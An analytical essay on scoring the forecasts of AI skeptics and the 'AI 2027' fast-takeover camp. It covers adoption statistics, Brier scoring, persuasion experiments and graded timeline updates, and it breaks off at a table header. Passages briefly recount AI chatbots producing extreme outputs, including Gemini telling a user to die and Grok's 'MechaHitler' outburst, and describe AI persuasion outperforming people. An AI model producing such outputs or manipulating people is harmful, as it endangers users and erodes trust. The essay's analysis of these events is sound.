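In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey published *The state of AI in 2026*, which contains figures that both sides could cite. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting that AI had any effect on profit stayed at 37%. The 37% figure does not measure the size of the effect, so the gains could have grown at the companies that already had them.

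The guide gives a reason why using AI might not lead to profit or wider benefits. In competitive fields such as law, AI can feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use it to write more and longer arguments, they may work faster without anyone being better off.

National statistics may be starting to show productivity gains from AI. The Substack review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* at first found that the gains seen in individual studies did not appear in national data. In March 2026 its author wrote that newly revised figures showed signs of those gains.

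People on the fast side often cite the AI companies' revenue instead. A commenter on Second Thoughts argued that anecdotes about firms struggling to use AI should count for little against the "insane revenue trend". Revenue at least shows that customers will pay. Another commenter, apparently from Epoch AI, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate diffusion but admitted to them that revenue is also a flawed measure. Some customers pay for a chatbot they rarely open, and developers who pay by the amount of text a model produces may pay more for the same question when a newer model writes more.

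### Why both camps grow more certain

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call the debate about adoption "surreal" because people disagree even about the present. They attribute part of the impression that adoption is fast to instant deployment. People who bought a home computer in the 1990s had often waited years for prices to fall and had meanwhile practised at work or at a friend's house. Now everyone has to decide whether to use each new AI capability as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling of speed as a bias, but now accept that instant deployment probably made diffusion slightly faster.

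Each camp also tracks the step it considers important, so each finds what it expected in every new survey. People who think capability is the main obstacle track the number of users, which keeps rising, while those who think organisations are the main obstacle track hours and profits, which have moved little.

They should gain much less confidence from this than they do. Evidence supports one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose someone in the fast-takeover camp thinks ChatGPT's growth had a 90% chance of happening if their view was right and a 30% chance if the normal-technology view was right. The growth should then triple the odds they give their view over the other. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect popular products to reach people quickly, so the 30% should perhaps be 80%, in which case the odds should rise by only an eighth.

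The normal-technology view predicts a slow rise in profits, but the "AI 2027" scenario depends on what happens in a few laboratories and doesn't require ordinary companies to be making money from AI in 2026. Most adoption statistics are therefore weak evidence for either view.

The two camps choose different measures of diffusion, but both can accept the same figures: 10% of firms used AI in production, 17.3% used it in some function, and 37% of the companies McKinsey surveyed saw an effect on profit. A reader can understand what the Census Bureau asked in November 2025 without any view on superintelligence, so the difference falls well short of theory-laden observation in Kuhn's strong sense.

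The disagreement about doctors comes closer to Kuhn's case. When a doctor checks a diagnosis with a chatbot, Narayanan and Kapoor see a sensible use of an unreliable tool to catch errors. Alexander sees a "deeper and more intimate" use of AI than reading a sepsis score. Their expectations affect how they describe the same act. Both camps would still understand a study of how often doctors change a diagnosis after consulting a chatbot.

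### The four questions

The senses of "diffusion" can be explained with few other disputed terms. A person can describe access, weekly use or profit without mentioning AGI or control, so an adjective or a short phrase usually clears up the confusion. The early senses also mostly nest, since everyone who uses a product has access to it, and a firm that has reorganised its work around AI uses AI. They therefore don't conflict as the two senses of "planet" did.

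The camps do divide over AI companies that use their own models to do AI research. Alexander counts this as the most important kind of adoption. Narayanan told O'Reilly that people focus too much on the AI companies, and that he was talking about "all the other companies". If Alexander is saying that adoption is fast in the laboratories and Narayanan that it is slow in the rest of the economy, both could be right.

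The underlying disagreement is whether laboratories can keep improving AI without the rest of the economy. Narayanan gives the normal-technology answer in his slides: "Learning from the internet is over." On this view, AI now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption limits progress in AI itself. In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor also said that building strong AGI would require a feedback loop with the real world. The AI Futures Project, as in the argument about self-driving cars, expects AI to need less data as it improves, and so to depend less on real-world feedback. Each side's choice of measure therefore follows from a factual claim about how AI learns, which both sides can state and argue about.

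The two sides refer to the same firms, doctors and products, and they accept the same surveys as evidence, though they weigh them differently. But they have not agreed in advance which measure will count. If someone had predicted in August 2025 that 15% of American firms would be using AI by Christmas, they would have been right according to the Census Bureau's new survey question and almost certainly wrong according to the old one.

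## What scoring two forecasts against each other requires

The forecast about American firms at Christmas 2025 had a number and a date, but scoring two forecasts against each other takes more. Both forecasters have to mean the same event and accept the same resolution criterion, the written rule for deciding whether it happened. Each has to give a probability, with the same deadline. They should also forecast at about the same time, because someone who waits a year knows more.

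Published claims about AI often fail one of these conditions. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be correct, because the researcher is predicting when the first AGI system will exist and the economist is predicting when it will affect the economy. Even "by 2027" can mean either before the year begins or before it ends, and in the *AI 2027* scenario nearly everything important happens during that year.

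Sarma and colleagues also mention a much better question. In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%. They disagree widely about a single event with a deadline, and mathematicians have a settled way of deciding whether a proof is correct. Someone would still have to specify how much human help the AI may have.

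### Anna, Ben and the end of 2027

Suppose Anna gives a probability of 0.7 to "AGI by the end of 2027" and Ben gives it 0.1. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, depend on whether the event counts as having happened.

| | Anna (0.7) | Ben (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI counts as having arrived | (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 | (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 |
| AGI counts as not having arrived | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.1² = 0.01 |

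Suppose that at the end of 2027 the best AI matches a well-educated adult in all ten domains of the psychometric definition but still can't do most paid work. Anna and Ben agree on all of this, so who won depends only on the definition the judge uses. A judge who uses the psychometric definition will say that Anna won easily, and one who uses OpenAI's charter will say that Ben did.

If Anna meant psychometric AGI and Ben meant economic AGI, she scores 0.09, he scores 0.01, and both forecast well. Ben's lower score doesn't make him the better forecaster, because his question may have been easier, and anyone can score close to zero on an easy question such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

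Forecasters use the Brier score because it gives them no reason to exaggerate. If someone believes the chance of an event is p but announces q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what forecasters announce, so they do best by announcing exactly what they believe. If Ben believes 0.1 but says 0.01 to sound firm, his expected score worsens from 0.09 to about 0.098. The penalty is small, but it adds up over many questions.

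One event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, however. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so Ben could be an excellent forecaster and still score 0.81 on this question. Judging skill requires a record over many questions, and nobody has one on the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

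### Writing a rule that both camps would accept

Forecasting sites can't just ask when AGI will arrive, because someone has to be able to check the answer. Instead they list specific feats an AI must perform, as Metaculus does for its "weakly general AI" question. Sarma and colleagues note that these narrower criteria are easier to meet, so the sites' dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. A forecaster can therefore score well on such a question without being right about the matter in dispute.

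The camps' joint definition of strong AGI is a better starting point, but it needs a test. Under one possible rule, which neither camp has proposed, a panel named in advance would draw ten occupations at random before 1 January 2031. A single AI system would then get a month's practice in each, and it would count as strong AGI if it worked at least as well as top professionals, and more cheaply, in nine of them.

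Both camps could object to this rule. Narayanan and Kapoor might say that a month's trial isn't real deployment. The fast-takeover camp might say that a company could have such a system and never give the panel access to it. The law may also forbid an AI to do some of the jobs, so the rule would have to specify whether a banned trial counts as a failure or voids the question. It is much better to raise these objections before the result is known.

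Another approach is to score several events instead of one. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Both camps could give a probability and a date for each. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably leave long gaps between the three dates, and the fast-takeover camp would leave short ones, so the gaps could be scored too.

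### When both camps expect the same thing

Even a perfectly worded question can't separate the two camps if they make the same forecast. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini ran into this problem at the July 2025 workshop, where two days of looking turned up no near-term disagreement that both sides held strongly. According to the joint statement in Asterisk, both camps think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. They expect early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with people still doing most of the work and no AI able to discover new science independently. If an AI makes such a discovery sooner, both camps will have been wrong, and readers won't learn which one to trust.

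As with ChatGPT's growth, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one camp over its rival. It is the probability the first camp gave to the result divided by the probability the rival gave. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fast-takeover camp gives a probability of 0.80 to an AI matching experts on some benchmark by the end of 2027, and the normal-technology camp gives 0.75. If it happens, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.75, or about 1.07. A reader who thought the two camps equally likely to be right should move from 50% to about 52% for the fast-takeover camp.

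Ten independent results of this kind, all successes, give a ratio of about 1.9 and move the reader to about 66%. But a camp that says 0.80 ten times expects two failures, and each failure counts against it with a ratio of 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8. The ratios for eight successes and two failures multiply to about 1.07, so ten questions would typically move the reader's estimate no further than one success does. The results wouldn't be independent either, since one new model often raises the scores on several benchmarks at once.

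Asking for numbers would help, because two people who both say "probably not" can have quite different probabilities in mind. The "AI 2027" team wrote that they agree "only barely" that strong AGI won't arrive before 2029. Suppose they give its arrival by then a probability of 0.45, and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 0.05. If strong AGI doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, in favour of the normal-technology camp. That one result provides nearly as much evidence as ten straight successes on the benchmark questions. If strong AGI does arrive, the ratio is 9 in favour of the fast-takeover camp. The workshop may therefore have missed some disagreements because it looked for strongly held ones.

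Much of the joint statement can't be scored as written. Both camps believe "it is possible" that AI will match experts on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but almost any outcome is consistent with that claim. They also wouldn't be very surprised if AIs still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, but that gives no probability to score.

A footnote about those booking failures is more useful. The "AI 2027" team thinks such flaws will plausibly be fixed within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. If both sides replaced those phrases with probabilities, they would have a real bet about an everyday task, though they might have to wait until 2035 to settle it.

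### A story with dates and a theory without them

The two camps have also published different kinds of work. "AI 2027" is a story that gives dates for its events. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the AI as Normal Technology guide that the core of their thesis is "the underlying causal framework", not any specific effect AI might have.

Marking a whole dated scenario right or wrong is unfair and pointless, because nobody expects every month of it to come true. A scorer needs the authors' probabilities for separate milestones, and their medians supply some of these. For example, Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for strong AGI means he gives it a probability of 0.5 of arriving by about then. Narayanan and Kapoor have published no comparable number.

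When they tell readers not to change their minds over a disappointing model or a breakthrough, they are in effect saying that the likelihood ratio for any single release is close to 1. This follows from their theory, which is mostly about what happens after a company has a capability. A release mainly shows what a model can do, so it is weak evidence for or against that theory.

The AI Futures Project takes the opposite approach. In early 2026, it cut one of the figures behind its forecasts to a year because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model. It also calls METR's trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete the best single piece of evidence for when AI will automate coding, despite the trend's flaws. The same model release can therefore be evidence to one camp and almost irrelevant to the other, even when both understand what the model did.

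We therefore need to ask what would count against each view. Narayanan and Kapoor have already said that recursive self-improvement and strong AGI within the decade would count against theirs. Fast economic growth could too. As Sarma and colleagues recount, Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 that a "slow" takeoff would mean the economy doubling in four years before it ever doubled in one. A four-year doubling is growth of about 19% a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual gains like those from electricity or the internet, so even 5% annual growth in rich countries would be hard for them to explain if it lasted several years and was clearly due to AI.

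The fast-takeover camp's dates are easier to refute than its theory. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years of the joint statement. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, that will count against their forecasts, but they could still say that the research loop will produce runaway progress once it starts. Testing that claim requires observing what happens when a company automates its AI research. If AIs did nearly all the research for two years and progress stayed at its old pace, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

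Others besides Narayanan and Kapoor hold views that a single disappointing year would not refute, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more open about it.

### Looking for something only one side can explain

Feyerabend proposed deciding between incommensurable theories by finding a new phenomenon that only one of them can explain, as Einstein did with Brownian motion. The AI debate needs a similar test, ideally one with a numerical result.

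The best candidate for scoring the two sides' forecasts against each other is how quickly an AI learns work that its makers didn't train it for, which the workshop's organisers suggested measuring. The normal-technology camp expects this learning to take far more real-world feedback than the fast-takeover camp does. A reader who commented on the joint statement asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AIs would handle complex travel bookings after seeing 10 examples instead of 10,000.

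Researchers could test this by taking each new system from a company that is automating its own research, giving it jobs from ten unrelated fields, and counting how many examples it needs to match a competent new employee. If the count fell from thousands to a few dozen in most fields while the company collected no extra data from them, the fast-takeover camp would have predicted the result, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have no obvious explanation for it. If AIs took over nearly all AI research and the count barely moved, the positions would be reversed.

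The choice of fields would matter a great deal. Toner and colleagues point out that in many fields even the best experts can't reach an answer by reasoning alone and have to run one experiment after another. An AI might learn bookkeeping from twenty examples and still need years of trials to develop a drug. The test should include both kinds of work, and someone independent would have to check what data the company had used.

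The speed of AI research is another candidate. Some companies have begun to measure how much computing power they need to reach a fixed level of training performance, which shows how fast their algorithms are improving. Suppose better algorithms normally cut that amount to a third in a year. With the tenfold research multiplier that "AI 2027" gives for June 2027, the same cut would take about five weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that result and still deny that it would transform hospitals, so this measure tests only the part of the fast-takeover story that happens inside the laboratory.

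The normal-technology camp could test the workshop's "expanding pie" model instead. If that model is right, AI companies that automate their coding should keep hiring people for new kinds of work. The AI Futures Project could explain a year of such hiring as a temporary stage, since many of the staff stay busy until mid-2027 in its own scenario, but it would have more trouble explaining five years.

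The workshop's organisers found that each camp can explain away almost any result, but this is much easier to do once the result is known. The test works only if both camps write down beforehand what they expect and what results would count against their view. Even then they may continue to disagree, as superforecasters and AI experts did after months of structured debate in a tournament on existential risk.

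### The measuring tools, as of October 2026

Hardly any of these measurements exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that people put too much energy into prediction when "we lack ways of resolving those predictions", and that better measurement of the present should come first. Their main project for this was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In September 2025 they planned to turn it into an early warning system. They said explicitly that HAL is not about prediction, but if it worked, forecasters could use it to check whether some of the events they predicted had happened.

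*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) described the system the following month, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, has since accepted the paper. The system runs existing tests in a standard way on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. The paper reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Using a standard method makes scores from different companies easier to compare, but the system is still far from being able to warn people when AI is about to change medicine.

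Kapoor and Narayanan have also co-written a proposal to measure AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Scoring the bet about booking flights requires this separate measurement. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would still be a terrible travel agent if it sometimes booked a flight to London instead of Paris.

The Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank, has worked on the problem mostly by bringing people together. Steve Newman, whose earlier start-up became Google Docs, had been unhappy with how AI is discussed, and he announced the institute's founding in Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*. His newsletter had already published an essay on the question, which appears on LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. Narayanan and Kapoor thanked the institute for its efforts to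 find indicators that might decide between the two worldviews.

Newman was also one of the lead organisers of the July 2025 workshop, and its report from January 2026 contains the most detailed public list of indicators. Toner and colleagues picked out three as both valuable and feasible to collect now:

- the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete
- the pace of progress in AI research
- the impressions of researchers inside the companies

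They knew of no benchmarks for proposing research ideas or setting a research strategy, the steps AIs would have to take over last. Much of the other evidence belongs to AI companies, which publish it when they choose to.

Indicators may also disappoint people who want a clear signal. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating them as "trip wires", because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy. When an AI crosses a threshold, people argue about what the threshold means, as they did over GPT-6 Astra.

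The two camps ended their joint statement by saying they were working together on metrics to tell their predicted futures apart, and told readers to "stay tuned". Eleven months later, there is no sign that they have jointly published any.

A newer project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), has come closer to what scoring requires. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) introduced it in May in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do, because benchmark tasks are short, cheap to run and easy for a computer to grade. CRUX instead gives agents a few long, messy real-world tasks and closely studies what happens. The first task was to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

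CRUX's second study, in July, tested claims by Anthropic and another company, Weco, about self-improving AI. Agents tried to carry out AI research on questions from human researchers' unpublished work, and those researchers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but the graders rejected their papers. According to MINT Research's *CRUX's shadow evaluations test self-improvement claims from Anthropic and Weco* (2026), the co-authors recorded their own predictions before the agents started.

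That gives forecasters one event, one set of judges and predictions made in advance, on a question the fast-takeover camp considers central. The May paper's 18 authors include Newman and Toner, but nobody who wrote "AI 2027".

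## What the forecasts scored so far show

The CRUX study had judges and rules, but most forecasts in this debate did not, and people have had to work out afterwards whether they came true.

### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's most testable prediction is about forecasting and persuasion. They predict in the AI as Normal Technology guide that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", "particularly teams" with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". When Alexander disputed this, neither side had much data.

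In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, analysed nearly 19,000 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about a quarter of an hour, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers compared every persuader with that group.

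The experiment was designed to give the humans a good chance. The best persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which ten proposals everyone would argue for. They also had about eight hours of paid research time. After losing, 43 of them came back for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

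| Persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, against the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. By that measure, they were 6.0 points behind before the coaching, so the coaching seems to have helped a little, though the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. After adjustment for luck, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments beat the AI's average.

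The AI won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the AI was limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims.

In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

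### Has the persuasion prediction failed?

The humans were trained. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and the debaters had competed for nine years on average.

But the human persuaders worked alone, and the prediction is mainly about teams with simple tools. The chat software also blocked copying and pasting and kept them from typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues imposed these limits to keep out AI-written text, and they accept that the limits may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers. Because the AI's whole lead came from speed, three canvassers sharing a folder of such answers, a very simple tool, might have closed much of the gap.

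The word "meaningfully" is less of a problem. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Most campaign managers would call that difference meaningful. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months.

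These experiments mostly don't settle the prediction, because it is about people acting against their "self-interest". Changing your mind about a policy isn't an act against your own interest. Giving away 20 pence costs you 20 pence, but someone who cares about poor children may think it money well spent. The worry behind the prediction is presumably that an AI could talk people into handing over their savings or a password, and nobody in these experiments was asked to do anything like that.

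As worded, the prediction is still open, but the idea behind it now looks much weaker. Typed persuasion seems to be one of the few tasks, like chess, where a human limit, in this case typing speed, lets AI far outperform people. The tie at human speed partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since it suggests that the AI was no more eloquent than people.

Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor seems to have responded to the study. *At a glance*, their list of their main essays up to August 2026, includes no 2026 title about persuasion or forecasting.

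A fairer test would have an AI and human teams with prepared answers each try to talk people into a bad bargain, such as swapping a £5 bonus for a ticket that pays £20 one time in ten and so is worth £2 on average. An ethics committee might allow this if the researchers repaid everyone afterwards. Both camps could say in advance how many more swaps the AI would need to get for them to call the difference meaningful.

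### One forecasting cup

There is less evidence about forecasting. In 2026 an AI reportedly won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups, in which entrants forecast the same questions over a few months. This is notable because Alexander had agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that teams of people with simple tools were still the best forecasters.

One win is weak evidence, however. If ten of a hundred equally good entrants are AIs, an AI will win one cup in ten on average by luck. The chance of AIs winning four cups out of six against such a field by luck is about one in 800, so that result would be hard to explain by luck. Cups also mostly compare individual entrants, while the prediction is about trained teams. If the questions cover sport and share prices as well as elections, someone would have to score the geopolitical ones separately.

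"Meaningfully" has to be defined with a number here too. Narayanan and Kapoor think good teams are already close to the lowest error the data allow, so on their view the gap should stay small over hundreds of questions. A rule could set the limit at, say, a Brier score difference of 0.02.

### How the "AI 2027" team got 65%

The AI Futures Project put numbers in *AI 2027* so that people could check them, and in February 2026 it published the first assessment itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast events are progressing relative to the scenario, rather than whether the scenario came true. A multiplier of 1 means that a quantity is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving at half the predicted speed.

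The overall figure was about 65%, and the team used it to shift the scenario's dates. In the scenario, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which is late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

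Getting to a single percentage took several judgement calls, and some of them moved the answer a lot.

The first was how to average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The simple mean of all 15 was 75% and the median was 84%. The team thought this gave too much weight to computing power, so it grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave 58% to 66%. As a hypothetical example, if seven computing predictions ran at full speed and eight others at half speed, the simple mean would be 73%. If computing were one of four categories and the other three ran at half speed, the average of the categories would be 62.5%.

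Even when graders agree on the benchmark, the grade also depends on which score they use. The team had forecast that AIs would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the software-repair test, by the middle of 2025, up from 72%. It used 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as the best real score, which covers about a fifth of the distance. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, put the same model at 80% in August, or about three-fifths of the distance, and noted that a newer model reached 82% at the end of September. The two figures for Opus probably differ because one allows the model several attempts at each problem.

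The forecast for METR's measure of how long a coding task AIs can handle was hard to establish. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the team's published curve, because that curve contained an error.

Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, is the most awkward case to score. One of the team's members explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that it scored only 17% mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. The team's estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to its old estimate for the beginning of the scenario, so the comparison showed almost no progress. Revenue was easier to score. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, against a forecast of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion some months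 later than forecast.

None of these arguments depends on what "AGI" or "takeover" means. The team deserves credit for scoring its own forecasts more harshly than an outsider did.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put AI progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The team had dropped the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 computing forecasts, so this result and the earlier one come from different sets of questions. The difference between them does not by itself show that AI sped up in the spring.

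Its biggest miss was public salience, or how much attention ordinary people pay to AI. The survey it had chosen showed no rise. The team thinks AI is obviously more prominent than a year ago, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raises the possibility that it should have picked a better measure. That may be right, but forecasters can always improve their scores by changing the measure after seeing the result.

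Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. They used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

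If METR's estimate of the speed-up is right, the 2025 story "AI 2027" did better on this point than the more careful forecasting model the team built afterwards. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate covers one company and has a wide range, so it could easily change again.

### The parts of the story that resist a grade

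The team marked most of its qualitative predictions as on pace. It had predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to attract many users while coding agents began to change the programming profession. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) supports this prediction, reporting that OpenAI's and Perplexity's browsers with built-in agents struggled to attract users and that a checkout feature OpenAI tried with Walmart had poor results, while coding agents improved enormously.

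Some predictions failed. For example, in the scenario China recognizes the importance of AI in mid-2026 and consolidates its AI projects. The team says it would probably have heard by now if this had happened.

Other forecasts are too vague to score. In the story, companies update their models "frequently" in late 2025. The team thinks releases have become more frequent, but one reader had taken the passage to mean retraining every day or week. The story also has the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The team now estimates the gap at zero to two months, but the same reader asked which company was meant to be leading, since each is ahead at something different.

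Grok's MechaHitler episode is the best example of a scoring rule that seemed clear until it had to be applied. The AI Futures Project had predicted that ordinary use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved wildly and Google's Gemini told a user to die. A footnote excluded cases in which the user had provoked the AI, but there was no rule for mixed cases. Grok's outburst was only partly provoked, so the team left it as a "potential counterexample".

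### What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

People from both camps have graded Kokotajlo's earlier essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", which covers five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI-made propaganda, which didn't come.

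In both dated misses, events came sooner than Kokotajlo had expected. The propaganda miss fits the assessment of Narayanan and Kapoor, his best-known opponents, who praised the essay's technical forecasts and faulted its social ones. Alexander, his co-author, rated the technical forecasts just as highly. Because Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about nearly everything else that matters here, their agreement is some evidence that the technical forecasts were good.

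Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is weaker evidence than a scored one, however, because he wrote it as a story and gave no probabilities. No one recorded what other well-informed people expected at the time either, and a correct forecast deserves little credit if everyone else shared it.

Persuasion experiments give reason to reconsider Kokotajlo's missed forecast about AI propaganda. By 2026, AI could out-argue world-champion debaters in a typed chat, but it hadn't swung elections in the way people had feared. One reason, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, is that how many people see a message can matter more for mass persuasion than how good the message is. Narayanan and Kapoor could have made the same argument. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations have begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters, so Kokotajlo may have been early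 rather than wrong. Settling that would require a deadline after which the forecast counts as wrong.

### The forecasts that both camps signed

The joint statement in Asterisk contains three forecasts that the results of 2026 bear on.

The signatories think it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 one AI system will match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in three named technical reports. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, at least with one harness, suggest that this was reasonable to expect. If they had written "70% likely by the end of 2028" instead of "possible", someone could start recording results now to score the forecast.

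The table would have its own problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review which found that 2% of the questions in the mathematics part of MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, were invalid, as were 42% of those in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. If the answer key is wrong, an AI that repeats the key from its training data will outscore an expert who solves the problem correctly.

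Even a full table of scored forecasts wouldn't separate the two camps. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but, because they doubt the benchmarks, still expect powerful AI to take a long time.

**Everyday tasks at the end of 2029.** It is too early to grade the forecast about booking flights. Poor sales of shopping agents show that people don't use them much, but that could be because the agents fail or because people like choosing their own flights.

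"Reliably" can't be tested without a maximum failure rate. Suppose that the signatories agreed on a limit of one blunder in a thousand bookings. A tester would need about 3,000 bookings without a blunder to be 95% confident that an AI met it, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. An airline could run that test, though it would be expensive.

The forecast that AI will make no independent discovery by early 2029 already looks doubtful. In the summer of 2026 AIs proved dozens of theorems, most of them obscure. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is by a forecaster who had predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. When the proofs began to appear he decided that he had lost, but on a closer look he found the result more ambiguous than he had assumed.

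The joint forecast is even harder to settle because its claim that AIs will not be able to "independently discover new science" can be read loosely or strictly. On a loose reading, proving a new theorem counts, and the forecast has already failed, more than two years before its deadline. On a strict reading, the AI must also choose the question, and somebody must decide whether mathematics counts as science. When agents tried open-ended AI research for CRUX, human judges rejected their papers, which suggests that the forecast still holds on the strict reading.

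If the forecast fails, both camps will have been wrong. Suppose each had put the chance of such a discovery by early 2029 at 20%. Each would then score 0.64, worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, and readers would have reason to look for somebody who had expected faster progress than either. Each camp could still explain the result afterwards. The normal-technology camp could say that AI was always going to succeed in mathematics first, because mathematics needs no feedback from hospitals or law firms. The fast-takeover camp could say that its theory was right and its dates too late.

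### A shared forecast that one side has since dropped

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, two of the three no longer seem to hold that view. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than use a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AIs will be better than top human experts at virtually every task by the end of 2027, which is close to the joint statement's definition of strong AGI.

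Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, so the two camps now have a near-term disagreement with a deadline. If none exists by then, Kokotajlo's team will have been wrong about a forecast it made with some confidence.

The team's forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but the same update calls for an industry-wide pause. If companies or governments do slow down and the AI researcher doesn't appear, the team can fairly say that the condition wasn't met, and the normal-technology camp can say that the researcher would never have appeared anyway. A scorer would need to know in advance how long a pause must last, and how many companies it must include, to count as "substantial".

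### Sorting the cases

| Forecast | Graded by | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorable as written** | | |
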